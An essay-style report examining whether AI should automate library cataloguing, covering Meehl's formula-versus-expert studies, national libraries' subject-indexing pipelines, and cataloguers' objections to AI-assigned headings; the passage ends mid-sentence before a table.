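A defender of technology could also argue that few people hold the view called technochauvinism, though Thierer concedes that some enthusiasts talk as if technology could solve all the world's problems, and thinks others should call them out. But the professions that Meehl's followers studied tended to favour human judgement over formulas. In 1979 Dawes knew of four universities that used a formula to select applicants, and all four used it only for a first sift. A veterans' hospital gave up Goldberg's formula for diagnosing patients because it made obvious errors, although as far as Dawes knew, nobody had found a clinician who made fewer. In 1996 Grove and Meehl complained that most professionals still relied on their own judgement. They mainly blamed poor scientific training, but also fear of losing jobs and a general dislike of computers that compete with people.

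These people were hardly technochauvinists. Given their habits, a critic needs evidence that institutions now automate by default, although we can't infer from those habits how library directors buy software in 2026.

### What newer AI adds

The formulas of 1954 could use only information that somebody had already turned into numbers or categories. Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, points out that this restriction has loosened greatly. In 1986 Meehl noted that computers could barely recognise printed characters, and now LLMs can process a patient's written records. In a library, they can process the contents page and introduction that a cataloguer would read. Software can therefore do some of the noticing, which Dawes thought people did best, as well as the adding up.

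Recent results also show that AI can be useful in serious work before it is perfect. *An Optimist's Account of Artificial Intelligence* (Barrett, 2026) reviews a book by the journalist Josh Tyrangiel that describes a system for detecting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, at the Cleveland Clinic in Ohio. Deaths from sepsis at the hospital fell by 40% between 2021 and 2024. Its leaders don't give AI all the credit, since staff may have been more alert because they knew about the monitoring. Without a similar hospital that lacked the system, nobody can say how much of the fall it caused. The system also raises too many false alarms. Still, Tyrangiel is right that AI "does not have to be perfect to be useful", and Waymo's driverless rides in 2026 support his conclusion. The sensible test is whether a system does better than whatever the institution would otherwise use, which may be an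 overworked nurse or no description at all.

### The broken leg

Meehl himself supplied the most famous objection to formulas. Suppose a formula gives a professor an 84% chance of going to the cinema on Friday night, but the researcher then learns that the professor broke his leg a few days ago and is in a hip cast. Anyone would ignore the formula, because its makers left out broken legs, which are rare but decisive in this case.

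Grove and Meehl accept that such facts may each be rare but together affect many people. But they warn experts against finding such exceptions everywhere. A broken leg in a hip cast is unusual because anyone can check that the cast is there and everyone knows what it does. A parole board that feels a prisoner's attitude has improved may be wrong about the improvement, and also about whether it prevents crime. If experts were usually right when they overruled the formula, they would beat it overall, and the studies show that they don't.

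Grove and Meehl themselves point out a gap in this argument. Experts also disagree with formulas for worse reasons, such as weighing the same facts inconsistently, and these disagreements could hide some excellent corrections. Suppose an expert and a formula disagree about 200 yes-or-no cases. In 20 of them the expert has spotted a real broken leg, and is right 18 times. In the other 180 the expert is being inconsistent, and is right 70 times. The expert gets 88 of the 200 right and the formula gets 112, but someone who overruled the formula only for the broken legs would get 128 right.

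The best policy in this example is to follow the formula and overrule it rarely, for facts as plain as a hip cast. Grove and Meehl suggest something similar, although they knew of no study that had tested whether experts can tell real exceptions from imaginary ones. Studies of officials who override algorithms now provide relevant evidence. Such exceptions may be unusually common in archives; the burning of some of Peg's letters is one example.

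### Results that nobody can score

Meehl's comparison also requires a measurable outcome. Recht adds that there must be only a few possible answers and that predictions must be judged only by their average score. He argues that under these conditions statistical methods win "almost by definition". Suppose 100 prisoners have identical records and 70 of them stay out of trouble after release. Predicting success for all 100 gives 70 correct predictions. A parole officer who sees only the records cannot tell which 30 will get into trouble, and will probably make fewer correct predictions by trying.

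Recht is right that the scoring rule explains much of the result, but it can't explain all of it. Most of the experts in the 136 studies had extra information that could have helped them pick out the 30, and they still rarely won.

The average can also hide which mistakes a method makes. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (2015) concludes that doctors and formulas probably differ because they set different thresholds for diagnosing a disease. The makers of the mammogram program also had to set a threshold. The better method then depends on the disease and on how much harm each mistake does, and somebody has to judge that harm before scoring the methods.

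Sometimes there is no available outcome to check predictions against. Dawes says that universities would ideally admit the students who will have the most fulfilling careers, but nobody has a good definition of a fulfilling career, and universities would have to wait at least 20 years to see who had one. He suggests using an equal-weight formula anyway. This would make decisions consistent, but without outcomes to check, nobody could show that they were better than the admissions committee's.

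Dawes's example of a formula without a score comes from a dispute in Denver over which bullets the police should use. Policymakers told researchers that they cared about the bullet's power to stop an attacker, the risk of serious injury and the risk to bystanders. Ballistics experts rated each bullet on all three. The policymakers couldn't agree on how much each should count, so the researchers weighted them equally and found a bullet that stopped attackers better than the existing one and was less likely to injure people. All sides accepted it. Separating the technical question from the political one was a real achievement. But the two risks were almost perfectly correlated, so equal weighting came close to counting harm twice. That may be right for a police force, but it is a value judgement rather than a result of the calculation.

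Cataloguing includes both kinds of work. Deciding which decade a photograph comes from is close to Meehl's kind of problem, with a few possible answers and often a way to check. Describing Peg's letters is open-ended, because the paragraph could be written in countless ways, and according to Recht, Meehl thought open-ended questions needed an expert. The description may also go unchecked for another fifty years, until a historian who can tell whether it mentions the right things visits the archive.

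## Why libraries automate cataloguing, and how the systems work

The German National Library took in about 900,000 physical items and 2.6 million digital publications in 2023. *Automatic Subject Cataloguing at the German National Library* (Poley, Uhlmann and colleagues, 2025) lists 180,000 e-books and more than 1.9 million journal articles among the digital ones. The law has required the library to collect digital publications since 2006, so it can't choose to take in less. The paper, written mostly by the library's own staff, gives this volume as the main reason for automating. It also says that some kinds of publication, such as journal articles, would go undescribed without software.

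The National Library of Luxembourg is much smaller, but it had 74,756 uncatalogued digital files when Carlo Blum described its plans in *Artificial Intelligence Meets Cultural Heritage* (2025), a collection of papers from the Conference of European National Librarians. Blum says the backlog effectively prevents readers from using a substantial part of the collection. A reader might find an uncatalogued book while browsing the shelves, but would almost never find an uncatalogued file on a server.

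One argument for automation is that software can catalogue publications that staff would not get to. The German library stopped having people catalogue digital publications in 2010, and software began assigning them broad subject categories in 2012 and specific headings in 2014. The software therefore filled a gap that the library had partly created, although staff could hardly have kept up with the growth in digital publications since then.

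Libraries also say they can't find enough cataloguers. *An Extreme Multi-label Text Classification (XMTC) Library Dataset* (D'Souza, Sadruddin and colleagues, 2026) reports that German libraries index about 15,000 new titles a month, and that 17 specialists cover 28 subject areas at TIB, the national science and technology library in Hanover. In *Artificial intelligence as an instrument for smarter cataloguing* (2025), Koskas and Roche, two managers at the National Library of France, blame part of the shortage on government limits on civil service posts and on entrance exams that now give cataloguing less weight. *Augmenting cataloguers* (Korpet and Rees, 2025) reports that Manchester Metropolitan University has never had a full-time cataloguer and has no money for one. Chow, Deng and Zhu built the tool described in *Exploring the Future of Library Cataloging with AI and Multilingual Embeddings*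 (2025) because of staff shortages and the difficulty of cataloguing Chinese materials.

The remaining reason is that automation would free staff for harder work. Hannes Lowagie of the Royal Library of Belgium writes in the CENL collection that AI can take over laborious tasks and leave cataloguers the ones that need "nuanced judgement". Korpet and Rees would spend the time saved on work outside cataloguing, such as programming and research into what library users want. Koskas and Roche hope that automation will free cataloguers for more rewarding tasks, but they quote a guide from IFLA, the international library federation, that found few library uses of AI with demonstrated cost benefits.

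### From an e-book to a draft record

Suppose a publisher sends a library a PDF of *The Long Furrow*, the invented book on the history of the Women's Land Army. A cataloguer following the workflow in the Library of Congress's *ECD2 Final Presentation* would first search for an existing record and, if there was none, fill in a blank template by hand.

An automated pipeline starts by extracting plain text from the file, which can go wrong before any AI is involved. A scanned book may contain only pictures of its pages, and a badly made PDF can produce text with the columns jumbled together. The German system then guesses the language. It uses different models for German and English, so a wrong guess would send the book to the wrong model.

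To save computing time, the German library uses only the first 30,000 characters of a long text to choose a broad category and the first 50,000 (roughly 8,000 words in English) to choose headings. Its tests suggest that cutting texts at 30,000 characters reduces accuracy only moderately. Kähler, Konermann and colleagues (2026), in *Does generative AI supersede supervised XMLC?*, suspect that this is because the opening pages usually include the table of contents. But if Smith called her chapter on prisoners of war "Strangers at Harvest", the word "prisoner" might not appear in the part of the book that the software processes.

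Next, the software copies the title, author and publication details into the right fields. Many libraries use MARC 21, a format in which each kind of information has a numbered field, such as 245 for the title. Luxembourg's system, AutoCat, uses a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o to find these details in images of the pages. Staff fine-tuned the model on 300 documents, each paired with a record a person had checked. A simpler program finds the ISBN by looking for its pattern of digits.

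Many digital publications have no proper title page, which makes them harder to catalogue. Even when the page is clear, there can be several reasonable ways to fill in a record. In one example from Luxembourg, AutoCat processed a German-language history of the country's newspapers and gave the publisher's German name, where the cataloguer had used the French one. An earlier version of AutoCat had also included the names of the book's designers. Neither difference would stop a reader finding the book.

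Misidentifying the author could do more damage. Software can copy "Ann Smith" correctly and still link the record to a different Ann Smith. The Belgian library can use the names and ISBNs it detects to search other national libraries' catalogues and ISNI, an international register of names. An ISBN should lead to the right book, but a search for a common name will return many people.

### Systems trained on past records

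The pipeline next suggests subjects, in one of two main ways. The older systems learn from records that cataloguers have already made. The best-known example is Annif, a free, open-source toolbox from the National Library of Finland. The German library built its current system around Annif, and the national libraries of the Netherlands and Sweden belong to its user community.

Most of Annif's machine learning methods work from the words in a text. During training, the software learns which words tend to go with which headings, using thousands of texts that people have already given headings. Books about women's war work may often contain "billet", "ration" and "recruit", for example. When a new book arrives, the software gives each likely heading a confidence score. Scoring hundreds of thousands of headings one by one would be slow, so Omikuji, one of Annif's methods, sorts similar headings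 into groups and scores individual headings only in the most promising groups.

Such a classifier can't suggest a heading that was missing from its training records. This is a serious limit, because most headings are rare. The German library can choose from 1.4 million, and Poley and colleagues counted how often each one appears in its collection:

| Times used | Headings | Share of all headings |
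|---|---|---|
| Never | 1,181,836 | 84.2% |
| 1 to 9 | 167,126 | 11.9% |
| 10 to 99 | 43,463 | 3.1% |
| 100 to 999 | 9,545 | 0.7% |
| 1,000 or more | 997 | 0.07% |

A classifier can also pick up outdated terms from old records, as Broussard's argument about data would predict.

Annif also includes methods that compare the words of a text with the terms in the vocabulary. These need little or no training and can suggest headings that nobody has used before. But a word that matches a term may not be what the text is about. For example, *The Long Furrow* might get a heading about ploughing because ploughs make furrows, even though the title is a metaphor.

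The German library therefore combines four models. It trained one on full texts, one on titles and one on tables of contents. The fourth matches words. For a new book, the title model receives the first 150 characters, because about 90% of titles are no longer than that. The contents model receives the first 10,000. In the library's tests, the combination did better than any one model alone.

### Pipelines built on LLMs

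The newer family of systems uses an LLM to work out what a book is about and suggest terms for it. At the German National Library, Kluge and Kähler (2025), in *DNB-AI-Project at SemEval-2025 Task 5*, gave several LLMs a few example catalogue records and had each suggest keywords for a new one. Their software matched the keywords to the library's vocabulary, combined the results by vote and ranked the winning terms by relevance. This method needs a handful of examples instead of thousands, but running several models on every book takes a lot of computation, especially when a long text has to be split into pieces.

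Other researchers combine the two families. *A Hybrid Framework for Subject Analysis* (2025) pairs LLMs with a trained statistical model. One version asks the LLM for a set number of headings, then for twice as many on other aspects of the book, and then for more. The extra requests might catch the topic of prisoners of war, but they also give the LLM more chances to add marginal headings. *Characterising AI Models for Cataloguing* (2026) tries AI models on the entire cataloguing process, not just the subjects.

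Eric Chow, who co-wrote the tool for Chinese materials, has since built an agentic pipeline, meaning one in which an LLM carries out a task through a series of steps and can use other software along the way. According to PulseAugur's *AI agent pipeline automates Library of Congress subject indexing*, a summary of Chow's 2026 paper, the pipeline has four "skills":

- Conceptual analysis works out what the book is about.
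- Quantitative filtering reduces the list of topics, presumably using measures such as the Library of Congress's one-fifth rule of thumb.
- Authority validation checks the chosen terms against the approved list.
- MARC field synthesis writes the headings into the record.

These steps resemble a cataloguer's, which should make it easier to see where a bad heading came from. But an early error can still carry through to the end. If the analysis wrongly identifies farming as the main subject of *The Long Furrow*, later steps could produce a valid farming heading. In the pipeline's first evaluation, its results broadly agreed with professional practice but differed from it in specificity and in adherence to a recent rule change.

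### Matching, checking and storing the headings

LLMs can write terms that sound like approved headings but aren't. An LLM might suggest "British farm women in World War II", which a reader would understand but which would separate Smith's book from others on the topic. *Better Recommendations* (2025) deals with this by checking each suggestion against the Library of Congress's online database of headings.

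LCSH has rules for combining terms, so a system that looks up each term can still make mistakes. An LLM could write "World War, 1939-1945—Great Britain—Women", where every part is real but the last two are in the wrong order. Chan (2026), in *Grounding AI Subject Cataloguing in Standards and Policy*, connected Anthropic's Claude to the Library of Congress database and found that, with lookups alone, some of its decisions still weren't defensible. When Chan asked Claude to justify some of its decisions, it acknowledged relying on its training instead of citing the rules. The rules are in a manual of more than 300 instruction sheets, which Chan is converting into a form that Claude can search. In Chan's experience, people who aren't cataloguing specialists make the same kinds of mistake.

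Someone also has to decide how confident the software must be before a heading goes into the record. Suppose a classifier gives *The Long Furrow* these invented scores:

| Suggested subject | Confidence |
|---|---|
| Women in the Second World War | 0.62 |
| Women farm workers | 0.31 |
| Prisoners of war | 0.07 |
| Ploughing | 0.05 |

A minimum score of 0.2 would remove the mistaken suggestion about ploughing, but also the one about prisoners of war. A minimum of 0.04, which the German library used in one experiment, would keep both. Kähler and colleagues recommend a high minimum when nobody will check the results and a lower one when a cataloguer will, because a cataloguer can delete a bad suggestion but may not think of a missing one.

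The finished record then goes into the catalogue or to a cataloguer for review. AutoCat marks its records "AI generated". Undetected mistakes can spread because other libraries copy national libraries' records, and they can also end up in training data. Korpet and Rees plan to save their system's records as examples for future ones. This should help if staff correct the records first, but would otherwise train the system to repeat its mistakes.

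### Practice in Germany, Luxembourg and Belgium

The German National Library began its first automation project, PETRUS, in 2009 with software from an outside company. *Automated Subject Cataloguing at the German National Library* (Mergel, Kühler and colleagues, 2026) reports that, according to staff, the company's original developers gradually left for Silicon Valley and their replacements had to learn the library's needs from scratch. The company stopped developing the software in 2018. The library then built its own system, EMa (from the German for "cataloguing machine"), and began using it in April 2022.

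EMa assigns subject headings, broad subject categories and shortened Dewey numbers, which classify books by topic. It handles about 170,000 publications a year, according to the German National Library's *Benchmarking Automatic Indexing* (2025). That is many more than 17 specialists could manage, but a small fraction of the 2.6 million digital publications that arrived in 2023.

Librarians check samples of these records rather than approving each one. They rate each heading on a four-point scale from "very useful" to "wrong" and add any that are missing. The corrected records help train the next models. Staff can also compare EMa's category for an e-book with the one a person gave the printed edition. Over eight months, they could do this for 6,571 of 58,828 German-language publications. Those may have been easier to categorise, since books that also appear in print are more likely to have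 a conventional layout and subject.

The library justified automation by the volume of publications, but staff told Mergel and colleagues that it would not have happened without the director general's office, which started the work and kept supporting it. Automation has also required ongoing work. The section that develops EMa and manages online publications has about 30 people, and the library puts newly trained models into use several times a year. The German National Library's *Automatic cataloguing system* describes a further project to improve quality with newer AI methods.

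Luxembourg's library has been more tentative. It runs AI projects as experiments of about six months and is willing to drop those that don't work. Each project has a half-time AI specialist, an IT expert for a quarter of their time and one subject expert. AutoCat began with descriptive details such as titles and names. It did not yet assign subject headings, because the library had too few past records to train Annif and its collection is in several languages.

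Specialists in Luxembourg compare each field in an AutoCat record with a cataloguer's version and rate it perfect, okay, bad or unusable. They also judge whether the whole record is usable. They do this partly to find out whether AutoCat could run without human intervention. Early results were promising, but Blum wanted to evaluate 1,000 records. The library aimed to have a first working version by the end of 2025.

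The Royal Library of Belgium uses AI for three tasks and leaves final responsibility with its cataloguers. One program finds details on title pages. Lowagie reports that it could learn from as few as five examples, but needed 250 to 300 to handle the variety of real title pages. An LLM then corrects the details to fit the library's rules. It uses the same file of rules that generates the cataloguers' guide, which is sensible because staff can update both by changing that file. The LLM also chooses a subject category from the library's list, using a written explanation of what each category covers.

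Lowagie justifies the system by pointing to the growing number and variety of publications. He says it has brought "tangible and measurable improvements" in consistency and capacity, but gives no measurements. His account shows how a library can keep an LLM within its own rules, but not how much time the cataloguers save once the time spent checking results is included.

### Choosing the tasks and the standard

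The German and Luxembourg libraries automated cataloguing in opposite orders. The German library started with subjects, which need more judgement, because publishers usually supply the title and author and it had many past records for training. The Luxembourg library lacked such records, so it started with titles and names. Both choices were practical, but they depended more on each library's data than on which tasks suit a computer.

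TIB uses Annif for a more modest task, suggesting a subject area when a new record arrives without one, which helps to get the record to the right specialist. A colleague can probably redirect a misrouted record in a minute, but a wrong heading could keep readers from finding a book for years.

Koskas and Roche want managers and cataloguers to agree on which tasks are repetitive enough to automate. They point out that people disagree about what is tedious, since some cataloguers love subject indexing and others prefer the details of description. They also think presentation matters, because everyone except decision-makers is scared of an "indexing bot", but few people object to a tool that suggests terms.

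Libraries mostly judge the software by comparing its records with ones that cataloguers have already made. This comparison treats the cataloguer's record as correct by definition, so the software can match it but never do better. In Meehl's studies, by contrast, the counsellor and the formula could both turn out to be wrong when compared with a student's actual grades. Korpet and Rees plan a better test, in which a person catalogues the same item as the software and the researchers compare how well each record represents it. A library with a large backlog would also benefit from knowing how many readers use an automated record to find a book they would otherwise have missed.

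Which system scores best can also depend on the test. In the German library's 2026 benchmark, the best of the trained classifiers agreed more closely with past records, while the LLM methods did better when subject librarians rated the suggestions and when the right headings were rare.

A library that automates cataloguing often sets its own standard for the results. When the German library introduced EMa, it decided that automated headings need not follow its cataloguing rules as long as they helped people find things. Some trained cataloguers disagreed. The decision may be reasonable for an article that would otherwise have no headings, but the library is now reconsidering whether full automation is right for every use. A staff member told Mergel and colleagues that fully automated processes "do not deliver the results that we would like", and that feedback from people had become more important.

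## Why some cataloguers want the judgement left to people

Libraries usually score cataloguing software against the headings a cataloguer chose, as if every book had one correct subject. Birger Hjørland, in *Subject (of documents)*, argues that people decide on a book's subject, for a purpose and for certain readers, rather than finding it in the book. Some cataloguers think people should keep making that decision, and would object to automating it even if the software never made a mistake.

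### Deciding what a book is about

Most cataloguing treats the subject as something inside the book. The Library of Congress's one-fifth rule, for example, depends on how much of the work deals with a topic, not on who might want to read about it. Hjørland calls this the content-oriented view. He prefers the request-oriented view, in which the cataloguer thinks of the questions readers might bring to the catalogue and decides which ones the book would help to answer.

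If a library for feminist studies buys a book about Napoleon, it presumably does so because the book discusses women of the time, and its readers will look for the book under that topic. A general history library could reasonably file the same book only under Napoleon.

A cataloguer who read the book more carefully would still have to choose. In 1968 Patrick Wilson, a theorist of librarianship, considered four ways of finding a book's subject: identifying the author's purpose, judging which element dominates, counting the concepts and references, and working out what a reader needs to understand the work as a whole. These can give different answers. *The Long Furrow*, the invented history of the Women's Land Army, might be meant to win the women recognition and still mention tractors more often than women. Wilson concluded that a work's subject is indeterminate. Hjørland thinks Wilson gave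 up too soon, because one description can still be more useful than another to a particular group of readers.

Hjørland gives the example of "Studies in Crop Variation", an article that the statistician Ronald Fisher published in 1921. It is about crops, and an agricultural index should list it under that subject. But Fisher also developed new ways of analysing data in the series it belongs to, and people in other fields came to value the article for what they learned from it about experimental design and sampling. Hjørland therefore defines a document's subject as its potential to inform people and advance knowledge.

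Fisher's article is a poor example for preferring cataloguers to software, because a cataloguer in 1921 would have had to foresee decades of developments in statistics to identify its later subject. Hjørland himself suggests that once other papers have cited the article, software could identify that subject from how they cite it. His point about purpose doesn't exclude software, since a library could tell an LLM which readers it serves. But it is a reason not to give every library the same headings, as already happens when libraries copy each other's records to save money.

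Hjørland adds that headings are never neutral, because each one makes a book easier to find for some uses and harder to find for others. He says the same of algorithms, because they assign subjects according to their programmers' knowledge and theories. Broussard makes a similar point about software in general.

In *LCSHBench*, Kwok Leong Tang (2026) accepts that choosing a subject takes judgement, but concludes that cataloguers largely agree about a work's topic and differ in how they express it. Harvard, Columbia and Princeton had each given subject headings to the same 465,187 works. The three libraries' headings had at least one main term in common for 93.3% of these works, but were identical for only 39.4%.

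These figures are evidence against the idea that subjects are a matter of taste. But the three libraries belong to American research universities that follow the same rules and serve similar readers, so Hjørland would expect them to agree. A feminist library might disagree with them about Napoleon. Hjørland also points out that indexers who share a bad principle can agree with one another and all be wrong.

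### The Salween Peace Park

Laura Daniels's *Leave the Judgment to Me* (January 2026) describes one such judgement in detail. In May 2025 Daniels, who directs cataloguing and metadata services at Cornell University Library, had to catalogue *Possessed Landscapes*, a forthcoming book by the anthropologist Tomas Cole. The book is about the Salween Peace Park in south-east Myanmar. Indigenous Karen communities manage the park, which dates from 2019. According to the publisher's summary, Cole explains the park's creation through Indigenous ideas of ownership and autonomy, and argues that the demand for a protected area is closely tied to the demand for self-determination.

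Daniels first noted five possible topics: the park, Indigenous sovereignty, land conservation, Indigenous cosmologies and Indigenous ways of knowing. The park seemed important enough for Daniels to look it up and consider adding its name to the approved list. But Daniels decided that the book wasn't about the park, even though it described the park's creation, because someone who wanted information on the park would find little that was relevant.

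LCSH redirects people looking for "Indigenous knowledge systems" to the term "Ethnoscience". Daniels thought this term treated non-Indigenous people as the norm and lumped all Indigenous peoples together, but found no better way to express the book's contrast between Indigenous and Western ideas about land.

"Sovereignty" is an approved term, but LCSH places it under international law and political science, which seemed the wrong area. A related term, "Self-determination, National", looked promising until Daniels considered its link with nationalism, which conflicts with the book's approach to land. In hindsight, Daniels would have thought more about "Autonomy".

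Daniels then tried the LCSH Recommendation Tool, a browser extension made by Tang. It uses the title, author, table of contents and summary to suggest headings, and checks them against the Library of Congress's database. It suggested six headings, where Daniels had chosen nine. Four of Daniels's topics had two headings each, one for social aspects and one for political aspects, such as "Protected areas—Social aspects—Burma". The table gives both lists in their original order:

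| Daniels | AI tool |
|---|---|
| Indigenous peoples—Land tenure—Burma | Salween Peace Park (Myanmar) |
| Protected areas (two headings) | Indigenous people—Land tenure—Myanmar |
| Land use (two headings) | Nature conservation—Myanmar |
| Ethnoscience (two headings) | Self-determination, National—Myanmar |
| Conservation of natural resources (two headings) | Political ecology—Myanmar |
| | Myanmar—Politics and government |

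The tool's first heading was the park that Daniels had ruled out, and its fourth was the term that Daniels had rejected as too nationalist. Both may well have come from the publisher's summary, which mentions the park twice and ends with the word "self-determination". The tool also used "Myanmar" instead of the approved form, "Burma", which is odd for a program that checks its terms. But its second heading is nearly the same as Daniels's first, and its heading on nature conservation is close to Daniels's last two.

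Daniels's own list is debatable. It has nine headings for one book, and *Better Recommendations* gives three or four as the usual maximum. It also leaves out the park, though a researcher who wanted to know why people created the park would be glad to find Cole's book and might well search for the park by name.

Daniels expects such quibbles and says that machines cannot quibble. That claim is too strong, because this tool gives written reasons for its suggestions, according to Yoko Ferguson's *Review of LCSH Recommendation Tool* (2026). The reasons may be poor, but a cataloguer can read them and disagree. The example is better evidence of how much thought a good heading can take than of how often software gets headings wrong, because Daniels both chose the preferred answer and assessed the tool against it.

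Daniels suspects that the analysis would have been "too superficial" and would have missed some of the options if the six suggestions had come first. A cataloguer who starts from a plausible list might correct "Myanmar" and delete a heading or two without asking what kind of sovereignty the book is about. That risk would remain even if reviewers caught every outright mistake.

Daniels calls the comparison preliminary and superficial. It used only one tool, though Daniels also tried that tool on several other books and found that it suggested some terms that seemed too broad and others that seemed too narrow. The tool had no access to the full text. Daniels, too, often finds the title, contents and summary inadequate, and accepts that more information would probably reduce some of the problems.

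The software has also changed since Ferguson reviewed it, when it ran on Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. The Chrome Web Store's *LCSH Recommendation Tool* page records a move to Gemini 2.5 Flash on 9 January 2026, months after Daniels catalogued Cole's book. That model is also old by late 2026.

Ferguson found many of the tool's suggestions too broad or irrelevant, but still liked its help with science and engineering theses on topics "beyond my knowledge and imagination". This need not contradict Daniels, who knew enough to see what was wrong with the suggestions. A cataloguer who doesn't know the subject well has more to gain from a list of possible terms, but is also less likely to notice a bad one.

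### Reviewing as a job

William Blueher, in *To Err Is Human, to Detect Errors Is Human-in-the-Loop* (2026), objects to what automation would do to cataloguers' work, regardless of its effect on the records. People are used to software checking their spelling, but Blueher thinks AI will reverse the roles and turn cataloguers into the "squiggly red lines" beneath a machine's mistakes.

In the Library of Congress's *Could Artificial Intelligence Help Catalog Thousands of Digital Library Books?* (2024), an interview about the library's experiments, Caroline Saccucci offered the reassurance that cataloguers would need to review AI output before the library published it. Blueher replies that this keeps people on only as reviewers, and that no cataloguer Blueher knows wants to be "a proofreader for a bot".

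More accurate software would not resolve this objection, and could make the job worse. If mistakes fell from one record in two to one in 500, reviewers would have few problems left to solve and would spend most of their time approving the software's output.

The objection also casts doubt on the promise that automation will free cataloguers for work that needs judgement. Working out what a book is about takes judgement, and the newer pipelines do it before a cataloguer sees the record. A library that automates subject analysis and keeps its staff to check the results gives the software the part of the job that many cataloguers find most interesting.

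Not everyone shares Blueher's distaste. Ferguson enjoys using the recommendation tool, and *Better Recommendations* quotes three researchers who had ChatGPT draft headings for theses and found refining a suggestion "less daunting" than starting from nothing. Some dull reviewing may also be worthwhile if it clears a backlog, though Blueher's argument is much stronger where staff already do the subject analysis well.

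Blueher's other complaints, about lost jobs and the environmental cost of data centres, don't depend on the quality of the headings either.

Years of reviewing AI output might eventually make the records worse. *Smart enough to mislead* (Frenzel, 2025) describes a trial at the London School of Economics in which staff used generative AI to assign codes from a classification scheme for economics. They found it useful, but felt that they were getting worse at assigning codes without it and becoming less familiar with the scheme. *Striking the right balance*, from OCLC, which runs the shared catalogue WorldCat, raises a concern about beginners, who have traditionally learned by making simple records and will need that experience to judge an AI's work.

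These are impressions and worries, and nobody in either account measured a loss of skill. But a library could easily miss such a loss until the people who learned to catalogue without AI retired.

### The dispute over ChatGPT's records

Much of the profession's distrust goes back to Richard Brzustowicz's article *From ChatGPT to CatGPT*, published in Information Technology and Libraries in September 2023. Brzustowicz had ChatGPT create MARC records for items in various formats and languages, from an easy one in English to one that had no record in WorldCat, and compared the results with WorldCat's records. Frenzel quotes his verdict that ChatGPT's records were "comparable to the professional catalogers' work". Brzustowicz also wrote that they often differed from professional records and that people should check them, so he was less enthusiastic than the quotation suggests.

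Miller-Nesbitt (2024), in *ChatGPT not Useful as a Tool to Streamline Library Cataloguing Processes*, reports that three letters to the editor disagreed, describing the records as full of errors and arguing that correcting them would use up any time saved. Chris Holstrom, in *Large Language Models (LLMs) and Cataloging*, also examined the records and found that ChatGPT had left out important fields, repeated values and ignored the agreed forms of names.

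According to Zwaaf (2025), in *AI's Potential in Library Cataloging*, one letter also criticised Brzustowicz's method because he had not published his prompts or explained how he chose the WorldCat records for comparison. Miller-Nesbitt adds that he tested too few items to generalise from and did not address the differences, some of them large, between the two sets of records. But a sample that small can't justify Miller-Nesbitt's title any more than it can show that ChatGPT is useful.

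Zwaaf, a trained cataloguer, tried a similar experiment with *A Troop of Gorillas* by Kelley Barth. The first record was poor, and a more specific prompt improved it only slightly. When Zwaaf asked for a summary of the book, ChatGPT called it "a fictional title" and offered to write one suitable for children. This illustrates well how an LLM can invent things, but the prompt supplied only a title and an author. A cataloguer who had never seen the book could not have described it either, but would hopefully have said so.

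*Creating and Evaluating MARC 21 Bibliographic Records Using ChatGPT* (Taniguchi, 2024) tested GPT-4 more fairly by giving it data from the sources a cataloguer would use. The model showed promise as an assistant but still made notable errors in names, titles, editions, publication details and series.

The letter-writers appear to have been right about the records of 2023. Frenzel had worried that people would take the article's claims at face value, and two years later *Better Recommendations* cited it for the finding that ChatGPT's records were as accurate as manual ones, without mentioning that this was disputed. Dobreski and Hastings (2025), in *AI Chatbots and Subject Cataloging*, were more careful and noted the criticism. Libraries can learn little from this about the models of late 2026, which need new tests.

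### Work the critics would hand over

Daniels would much rather have AI find duplicate records or transcribe descriptive details than suggest subjects. Frenzel also favours using machine learning to find duplicates, and reports that OCLC has removed millions of them from WorldCat this way. The German National Library, by contrast, began by automating the assignment of subjects.

Frenzel distinguishes this kind of machine learning from generative AI. Managing records in bulk requires consistent, repeatable results, whereas an LLM produces the most likely text, which may not describe the item accurately. Frenzel would still consider using generative AI to write summaries, and thinks it could be more reliable when combined with database searches and a library's own documentation. Frenzel therefore objects to letting an LLM create whole records unsupervised.

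Daniels's and Blueher's articles appeared in a 2026 issue of TCB, a journal for cataloguers in religion and theology, alongside several by people who had used AI. In *The Art of Cataloging Meets GenAI*, Eric Feikert describes using Microsoft Copilot to format tables of contents for catalogue records. In one example, Copilot corrected the capitalisation on the first attempt, but it often put chapters in a list when the record needed continuous text.

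A cataloguer can see a formatting mistake at a glance, so formatting is a sensible task to automate. The same is true of transcription if somebody has the title page to compare. Merging duplicates is riskier, because two records that look alike may describe different editions, and a reader can't find an edition whose record has been merged into another. OCLC says that its AI project still involves human oversight.

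### Full text and better tools

Defenders of automation can reply that Daniels's tool was given too little text. Daniels decided what kind of sovereignty Cole meant partly from a sentence in the introduction about "radically alternative regimes of ownership and sovereignty", which the tool never received. Software given the whole book might also have found that little of it described the park.

Daniels says that copyright prevents libraries from giving the full text to commercial LLMs, and that solving this would be expensive. This restriction is a serious obstacle for a library that relies on such services, but it does not limit what software can do. The German National Library already uses the opening pages of e-books in a system it built itself.

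Giving a chatbot more text doesn't guarantee better subject headings. Holstrom gave the free versions of ChatGPT and Copilot the full text of ten articles, and compared their headings with those they had produced for ten little-known books without the full text. A slightly smaller share of the headings for the articles were inaccurate, but both chatbots left out a topic more often. Articles and books differ in other ways, so the test can't isolate the effect of the full text.

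Tools have also come to work more the way Daniels did. Tang points to Chow's agentic pipeline, which works out the topics and checks the terms in separate steps. An LLM that can search the web and browse LCSH could look up the park and find where "Sovereignty" sits among the approved terms, as Daniels did. Daniels concludes that judgement is "exactly what AI is lacking", but much of the judgement in this example was gathering information and comparing options, which software may well get better at.

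Somebody has to decide which readers the catalogue is for before software can serve them. Daniels used the heading "Ethnoscience" while objecting to it, but a program that follows the approved list perfectly would use it without objecting. Cataloguers can propose new headings when the existing ones are inadequate, but they first have to want a different one.

Information Today's *OCLC introduces new AI tools to make cataloging faster and smarter* reports that OCLC's cataloguing programs now suggest subject headings and classification numbers while a cataloguer creates or edits a record, and that each library can choose which suggestions to see. A library that shares Daniels's worry could have its cataloguers settle on a subject before looking at the suggestions. This would save less time, but cataloguers could still use the suggestions to find topics they had missed. Holstrom found that the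 Library of Congress had given *Biking Uphill in the Rain*, a history of cycling in Seattle, only two headings, one on cycling and one on urban transport. The chatbots also suggested public health and climate change. Their wording wasn't in LCSH, but a cataloguer could have checked whether the book covered those topics and, if so, looked up the approved terms.

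## How accurate automated subject headings are

How high a score software could reasonably get depends on how often cataloguers agree with one another. Tang's comparison of 465,187 works catalogued by Harvard, Columbia and Princeton, published in June 2026, gives these figures:

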